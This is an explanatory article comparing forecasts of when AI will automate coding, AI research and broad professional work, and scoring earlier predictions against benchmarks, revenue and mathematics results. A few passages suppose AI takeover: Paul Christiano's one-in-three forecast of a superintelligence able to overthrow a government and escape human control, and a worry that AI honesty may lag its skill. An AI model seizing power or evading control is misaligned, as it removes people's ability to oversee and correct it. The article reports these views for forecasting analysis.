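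The best reply is that human experts also learn from limited data. A good lawyer has read far less than a language model, and a senior doctor has seen only a small fraction of the world's patients. So it must be possible to learn from few examples, and automated researchers could look for ways to make AI do it. If they succeed, existing textbooks, case records and a few months of supervised work might be enough to make AI competent in many professions.

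It isn't clear how hard that research would be. Researchers can quickly test whether a new training method makes a model better at coding, but finding out whether a model has become a good manager takes longer. The shortage of data would delay both training and testing. Forecasters who think AI companies will find a general method of learning from few examples can reasonably expect a short gap. If companies have to collect data separately for each profession, the gap could easily last many years.

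### Whether research skill carries over

Even an AI that automated all AI research might be poor at other jobs. A SAR must be able to judge which training methods are worth testing, but not what a jury will find convincing or when a patient is hiding something. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only "very roughly". This conversion determines when a simulated AI counts as TED-AI, so the model is much less informative about when broad competence would arrive than about SAR.

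METR's assessment measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far that progress carries over to messier work, so the assessment doesn't settle the question. AI improved a great deal outside software over roughly the same period, for example on freelance projects, but it still failed at more than four fifths of those projects.

AI companies could try to close this gap. Automated researchers would give them plenty of labour to build practice environments and grading methods for law, medicine and management. Whether this takes six months or ten years depends largely on how much each profession needs its own data and tests.

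Lifland and colleagues think TED-AI is less likely than SAR to arrive by the end of 2027. A company could have an AI that does all its AI research while still employing people to negotiate contracts, lead staff and deal with regulators. AI would then be improving AI without human researchers, but it would not yet be broadly competent.

### A worked example of the gap

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI automates coding during 2027, a 30% chance that it does so during 2028 and a 20% chance that it takes longer. The forecaster also gives a 40% chance that broad competence follows one calendar year later, a 30% chance that it follows two years later and a 30% chance that it takes longer still. These numbers are invented. Broad competence can then arrive by the end of 2029 in three ways:

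| Coding automated | Gap | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | One year | 50% × 40% = 20% |
| 2027 | Two years | 50% × 30% = 15% |
| 2028 | One year | 30% × 40% = 12% |
| Total | | 47% |

Now suppose another forecaster makes the same prediction about software engineers but takes the objections about compute, data and other professions more seriously. This forecaster gives only a 10% chance to a gap of one year and 20% to a gap of two. The total for broad competence becomes 5% + 10% + 3% = 18%, less than half the first forecaster's.

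Both totals assume that the length of the gap is independent of the date of automated coding. Without that assumption, the first forecaster's odds are consistent with any total from 20% to 70%, depending on which gaps go with which dates.

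## What probabilities do individual forecasters give now, and why do they disagree?

Many prominent forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Several of them explained their views to Dwarkesh Patel. Patel interviewed Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026). Patel also hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, and gave his own date in a reply to his critics.

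Three more forecasts come from news reports. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) covers Legg, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) covers Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) covers Sentinel, a forecasting group. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research listed both forecasts from March 2026, his own and Ajeya Cotra's.

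| Forecaster | Stated | Event | Forecast | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project authors | Nov 2026 | SAR in 2027 | Likely | Yes |
| AI Futures Project authors | Nov 2026 | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% | Yes |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, within a year | 1 in 3 | Yes |
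| Daniel Kokotajlo | Nov 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029 | Over 50% | Yes |
| Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | The same | About 20% | Not stated |
| Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not stated |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | Not stated |
| Shane Legg | Nov 2026 | Minimal AGI before 2028 | 65%, provisionally | Not stated |
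| Demis Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | Not stated |
| Sentinel | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) | Not stated |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Mar 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 | Mostly |
| Ajeya Cotra | Mar 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 | Not stated |

Greenblatt and Cotra's milestone is easier to reach than SAR because it compares AI with a company's actual researchers instead of top researchers. Their dates are still later, but they gave those dates eight months before METR published its assessment.

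Some disagreements are smaller than they sound. Mowshowitz explicitly contradicts the AI Futures Project by putting the probability of SAR in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If the project's estimate is 55% and his is 45%, almost no evidence from 2027 could show who was right. He also expects something close to SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI development, and would be surprised but not shocked to be wrong. He mainly objects that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

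Sceptics rarely give numbers. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He gave no date or probability, and because his claim was more about jobs than capabilities, someone could agree with him and still expect SAR next year. Erdil's 20% is more informative because it covers the same event and deadline as Kokotajlo's forecast.

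### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published more of its past forecasts than most groups, so readers can see why they changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (roughly TED-AI, as he uses the term) had been 2027 since late 2022, and in February 2025 he moved it to 2028. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* attributes the move mainly to an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, who had estimated how long AI would take to get from high benchmark scores to doing the real job.

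By then the group had spent months on a story set in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says they kept that year, which was Kokotajlo's most likely one, partly because changing it would have been annoying, and suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

Both Kokotajlo and Lifland then lengthened their forecasts:

- **July 2025.** Lifland moved TED-AI from 2031 to 2033, after correcting errors in the *AI 2027* forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI was slowing some developers down.
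- **August 2025.** Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that time horizons might reach eight hours by then. In fact progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, and even much larger training runs had brought no very large jumps.
- **November 2025.** Kokotajlo moved to about 2030 because events were running behind the *AI 2027* story. Lifland moved to 2035 because of early results from the new AI Futures Model.

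In January 2026, several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its predictions. The group complained that the newspapers had compared its old most likely year with the new model's central output, and in some cases had presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI had moved back by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

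The forecasts began to shorten in April, after Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's newer task suite and added results for the latest models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting, more insistently than before, that research would soon be automated.

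The table below gives their medians for coding and for TED-AI. The April 2025 coding dates are for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, coding | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, coding | Lifland, TED-AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | 2032 | January 2035 |
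| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |

During 2025, Lifland moved his coding date later by about two years and his TED-AI date later by nearly four, so the gap between them grew from one year to about three. Kokotajlo's gap grew from almost nothing to about one year. In early 2026, the dates for the two milestones moved together, by about a year and a half each.

In April 2025 Lifland got his date for TED-AI by adding a year to his coding date. The new model simulated the period between the two milestones, and it came out much longer. In January 2026 the model's medians for AC and TED-AI were nearly six years apart. Lifland didn't fully believe this gap and shortened it to allow for AI's help with chip design and the wider economy. His date for AC was a year and a half later than the model's, and his date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier.

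In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland again moved their AC forecasts about half a year earlier, to November 2027 and January 2030 respectively, mainly because they used coding uplift and revenue as well as time horizons. Their TED-AI forecasts did not clearly move earlier. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they had changed the model so that a company must retrain its AI before it benefits from a better algorithm, which lengthened the simulated time after AC. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which shortened that time.

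In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates of the group and gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, after METR's assessment, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues called METR's work the biggest single reason for the change. Since SAR includes AC, Lifland's median for AC must have moved from January 2030 to no later than the end of 2027, a shift of at least two years in twelve weeks. His date for TED-AI must also have moved much earlier, since even the most doubtful author gave it a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

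Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### One model, three forecasts

A reader of the April update asked what accounted for the difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland. The August forecasts for AC, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives for all three authors, go some way towards an answer:

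| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agreed on how soon AI might automate coding, since the dates by which they gave it a 10% chance are within five months of each other. Their 90% dates are 40 years apart because they disagreed about how long it could take if something went wrong.

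All three used the same model with somewhat different inputs, then adjusted the result by judgement. Kokotajlo mostly accepted his result, moving AC one month earlier. Halstead thought a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Halstead worried, among other things, that AI's reliability and honesty might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit how much coding a company could hand over. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, moving the model's date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he thought the later date looked better in hindsight.

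Much of the disagreement among these three forecasters is therefore about how far to trust a model they built together, and no particular fact about AI would settle that.

### Different questions and different evidence

Current forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. Legg's 65% is nearly twice Christiano's one in three, but Legg's figure is for minimal AGI, which only has to handle what most people can do, while Christiano's is for a system that could defeat a government. Such a system need not be good at every office job. According to Patel, Christiano thinks one trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

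Forecasters disagree about the gap between automated coding or research and broad competence, but comparing their published medians can give the wrong idea of its length. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, which puts TED-AI around 2034. Yet his median for the time between them, if parity comes before 2035, is only about 1.75 years.

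That isn't a contradiction. Suppose automating research takes one, two or six years, each equally likely, and the step from there to TED-AI also takes one, two or six. If the two are independent, there are nine equally likely totals:

2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 12

The median total is seven years and the median for the first step is two, so the medians for the two milestones are five years apart, even though the median gap is only two years. This happens because a long delay in either step makes the total long. If quick steps always went together, the totals would be 2, 4 and 12 years, and the difference between the medians would equal the median gap. Greenblatt thinks an early first step does tend to go with a fast second one, so he would expect a shorter wait for TED-AI if parity arrived in mid-2028.

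So Lifland's medians for AC and TED-AI, which were about three years apart in April, probably implied a shorter typical gap than three years.

Forecasters also disagree about how much to trust evidence from AI companies. METR acknowledged that much of the material Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Forecasters who accepted METR's conclusion changed their forecasts substantially. Mowshowitz thought these changes were right but late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing how fast they were moving internally for months.

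People outside the companies often see something quite different. One reader, Jim, said he used AI every day in his job and wasn't seeing anything like this, and he asked Patel whether he had a real job where he did the same. Patel, who has long complained that models learn poorly on the job, conceded much of this. He thinks it is totally wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. His forecast is about what automated research might lead to by 2030, so Jim's experience is compatible with it.

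Forecasters can also agree about future test scores but disagree about what those scores imply about AI's ability to do real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect it later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, and Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. A run of high scores would move Lifland's dates earlier by much more than Mechanize's.

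Assumptions about a deliberate slowdown matter least among the earliest forecasts, because nearly all of those forecasters assume there won't be one. Greenblatt allows for ordinary regulation in his dates but mostly ignores aggressive government action against AI development, though he says this may be a mistake.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo and Erdil have disagreed publicly for years. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled a November 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo. Cotra expected AGI to take about three times as long as Kokotajlo did, and Erdil expected it to take about three times as long as Cotra did. Kokotajlo's median was then 2027, a little under four years away, so Erdil's wait would be about nine times that, ending in the late 2050s. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median as 2055 to 2060, though the milestone there is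 economic growth of more than 5% a year in the United States.

Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. His forecast and Kokotajlo's used to be about 30 years apart and are now about 13 years apart. But the ratio between the times remaining hasn't shrunk, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence within about a year and 2040 is more than 13 times as far off. The ratios are rough because the milestones aren't identical.

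They also disagree now partly because they forecast different milestones. Erdil tends to forecast a very demanding one. When asked in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast about AI that could replace remote workers, he insisted that he meant "literally everything" they do. "Full automation" may include physical work as well. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap, because Patel also asked both of them how likely AI is to become more competent than any human expert before 2029, and they answered about 20% and over 50%.

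Different assumptions about a slowdown seem unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows the AI companies, while Erdil's may allow for that possibility. If Erdil thought there was a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent such AI before 2029, his estimate without one would be 20% ÷ 75%, or about 27%. To reach 50%, he would have to think such a slowdown 60% likely, which seems doubtful because he named a technical question as the main difference.

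The technical question is whether there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI through many orders of magnitude without more computing power or real-world data, perhaps packing ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify more than a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years. He says Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

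Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 as the next possibilities. He thinks progress would then more likely than not accelerate a lot. Weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns flexibly from all kinds of experience.

If superhuman AI before 2029 requires both automated research and a strong loop, then a forecaster who gives it more than 50% must be fairly confident of each, since two steps at 71% multiply to 50%. Here are some invented numbers for the two steps:

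| | Research automated in time | Strong loop follows in time | Superhuman AI before 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo-like view | 75% | 70% | 53% |
| Doubts only the loop | 75% | 27% | 20% |
| Doubts only the automation | 29% | 70% | 20% |

Erdil's 20% could reflect either kind of doubt, or both, but his own explanation fits the middle row best. He also expects fairly fast progress in the near future, with AI able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, by the end of 2027. Most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo is therefore about the gap, not about when AI will automate coding.

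According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's earlier doubts came from AI's slow progress in common sense, in acting on its own over time and in routine physical tasks. His argument in 2026 depends much less on what AI can't yet do.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's assessment. The first is that AI will automate AI research sooner, and Davidson thinks the evidence for this is strong. The second is that progress will keep accelerating after that, even with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson's view on the second changed only moderately, because a company could be automating research quickly while the feedback from better AI to faster research remained too weak to sustain itself. METR's evidence is mostly about the first conclusion and Erdil's doubts are mostly about the second, which helps to explain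 why the assessment affected the two camps so differently.

Cotra's analysis of the same assessment depends on a similar condition, that the acceleration compounds. If it does, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Erdil disputes that condition.

The two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that either would justify serious planning. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, so evidence four times as likely if the loop works as if it doesn't would raise it to 50%. A year in which AI did most of a company's research would probably provide evidence that strong, for or against, depending on whether progress sped up sharply.

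### Who makes these forecasts

Several of the forecasters have a stake in companies whose progress they are forecasting. Hassabis and Legg help run Google DeepMind, and Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. A company that is raising money or hiring researchers benefits if people believe its technology will soon be very powerful. But Erdil also works at Google DeepMind and gives one of the latest dates in the table, so researchers don't always make the forecasts that would benefit their employer.

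It can also be unclear how confident companies are in their predictions. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Greenblatt pointed out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that phrases such as "we expect" suggest a probability above 50%, while some of the company's other statements don't. He expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. Todd, however, judged that the dates company leaders predict have lately been only a little too early.

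People who forecast for a living have different incentives. A dramatic date attracts readers, and the AI Futures Project uses its dates to argue for policy. The November post that predicted SAR in 2027 also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The group's wish for a pause may have influenced its dates. Its record is some evidence against this, because the group published later dates throughout 2025 even though they weakened its argument and brought mocking headlines.

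The more serious problem is that these forecasters learn from one another. Kokotajlo has changed his dates after arguments by Lifland and Greenblatt, and partly deferred to both on coding uplift. Lifland couldn't remember exactly why he had moved his AGI forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thought it was at least partly because he spent time around people who expected it sooner. In her November post, Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Even the public disagreements involve the same people. A sponsor's notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) advertised an October panel on the intelligence explosion with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla.

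Agreement within such a group counts for less than it appears to. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The November update had six authors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, which is a guess, their combined forecasts would provide as much information as those of 1.5 independent forecasters.

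Selection makes this worse, because people who think AI is about to transform the world are more likely to spend their careers forecasting it, while someone who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to publish quarterly updates. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs centres on an intelligence explosion. Expert panels recruit more widely and give much later dates.

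In 2021 Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates and corrected for that. He dropped most of this correction over the next few years as AI improved faster than he had expected.

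## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Nobody can fully score forecasts of broadly competent AI, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. But forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and other things that become known within a year or two, and several groups have compared these predictions with what happened. Since 2022, most of these predictions have been for slower progress than occurred, with some important exceptions.

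### Benchmarks and revenue

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while AI experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

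The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't just cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extends the current trend, or even one that assumes nothing will change. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours both rules.

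The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They expected much faster progress than most AI researchers do, and half of them thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

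| Measure | When the survey closed | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing public software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
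| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. That was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, as *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out. The median before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. These errors mostly cancelled out in the average.

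Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so people had a fairly good sense of their own uncertainty. For revenue, only 58% did. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, while the usual assumption was two- to threefold growth. The survey's starting figure for revenue was also out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the usual assumption would have given at most $19.2 billion.

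Todd looked at forecasts over a longer period, the 18 months to October 2026, and included his own, some of which he had made as a member of the LEAP panel. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
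| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

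Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big an advance as one from 10% to 20%.

If most forecasters made the first of these mistakes, the misses on the five measures in the table come largely from a single mistake about whether the acceleration would continue, so they aren't five separate pieces of evidence.

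### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared the story's dated predictions with events. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the story and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. In the story, the leading company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

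They put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later added that preliminary data through July 2026 suggested about 75%. The 65% depends on how they combined the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, so they averaged within each subject before averaging across subjects. A plain average of the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

The results varied a lot by subject:

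- **Coding benchmarks were slow.** The story had AI at 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%.
- **Time horizons have two grades.** They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error.
- **Revenue was slightly ahead.** OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year, compared with a predicted $18 billion.
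- **Coding uplift was behind.** The AI Futures Project thinks this grade may be unfairly harsh. The authors had overestimated the uplift in early 2025, before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, so AI had to make up for their bad starting point as well as improve.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the grade to correct their dates. The story places the whole progression from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those waits become 32 and 51 months, so the progression runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it runs from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo favored a later range, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff. This method assumes that the later stages will be delayed by the same proportion as the early ones, even though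 the later stages depend on AI automating research, which hadn't happened in 2025.

Kokotajlo also published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, which described the next five years year by year. Astral Codex Ten, whose author later worked on *AI 2027*, calls it remarkably accurate and lists three mistakes. Compared with his predictions, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years early, and the United States restricted chip exports to China more than a year early. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come.

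### Time horizons in 2026

Wave 8 of the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that more than seven months of the year remained.

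The panel's forecast of an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is about 1.2 doublings over the eight months to the end of December, or one doubling every seven months. That matches METR's original long-run trend, but horizons had been doubling about twice as fast since 2024. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the forecast would have been about 7.5 hours. The panel's numbers therefore match an extension of the trend since 2019 that ignores the recent acceleration, though the panelists may have reasoned differently.

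Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake despite following the subject closely. In January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 tasks thought to take people more than eight hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

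This correction may not have made her forecast more accurate. In November METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, which is much closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her revised one. But that figure comes from new, harder tasks, and the models' horizon on tasks like the old ones might be longer.

### An open problem in mathematics

The largest known miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 30 years, around 2054. An OpenAI model solved one after 21 months. In the previous round, researchers had expected AI to do a similar task by about 2050, so another year of progress had not led researchers to expect it sooner.

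The researchers' median of 2054 still left some chance of 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a median wait of 30 years implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. One event at such odds could be bad luck for the forecasters, but bad luck is harder to believe when AI also won its Olympiad gold against long odds and solved hundreds of other open problems.

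The LEAP panel did better, though its question is harder to score. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Forecasts for 2040 varied widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he forecast 40% for 2030, twice the panel's figure. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis's remark at the start of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or hype. The estimate turned out to be only a few months early, although a rival company solved the problem first.

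Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because a problem counts as solved in the LEAP question only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The Institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. The 2027 question will therefore resolve as "no", and Mayland's forecast will score very well, even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Some of the panel's low probabilities may reflect this rule more than doubts about AI.

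Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has similar conditions. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs in mathematics, according to Todd. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

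### Forecasts that came too early

Some prominent forecasts have failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 well-known predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, of which only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
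- Elon Musk: AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks: AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

This seems to contradict Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if a leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. But the Ledger gives a forecast the same mark whether the predicted event comes three months late or 30 years late. It also picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most of what the same people say. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions, marking 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These totals don't show whether the wrong predictions expected progress too early or too late.

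How late Amodei's forecast was depends on whose code is counted. By February 2026, Claude Code's creator was using AI to write all of their code, but few companies used AI that heavily. Altman's forecast was more accurate for programmers than for other office workers. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, while agents meant as personal assistants struggled to attract users. Hinton's forecast, the only one of the four about the loss of a whole profession, is already more than five years late.

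AI has also had little effect so far on overall employment and output. Most forecasters expected this, and Todd counts it among the things he got right. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

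Revenue was surprisingly high, but forecasters could underestimate it by half and still be right that most firms would notice little change. Sales of $100 billion a year are enormous for two young companies but only about 0.1% of the world economy.

### Did anyone predict the order?

The survey by Grace and colleagues is one of the better tests, because one group of researchers gave dates for many different abilities in 2023. They were right that AI would early on learn well-specified programming, such as building a payments website. But they thought AI would be able to wire a house before it could do mathematical research, and the research came first. They also expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics more than two decades after it could build the website, but it could do both by 2026.

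Cotra's January forecasts allow a similar test over a shorter period. In each of five fields she chose one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August:

| Field | 80% task | 20% task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |
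| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |

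The journal paper is doubtful. AI had proved results that might be good enough for one, but several people told Cotra it couldn't yet explain them well enough to write the paper on its own.

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of the year (five times 80% plus five times 20%). Three or four were done with more than four months left, which is close to what a well-calibrated forecaster would expect. Her own impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

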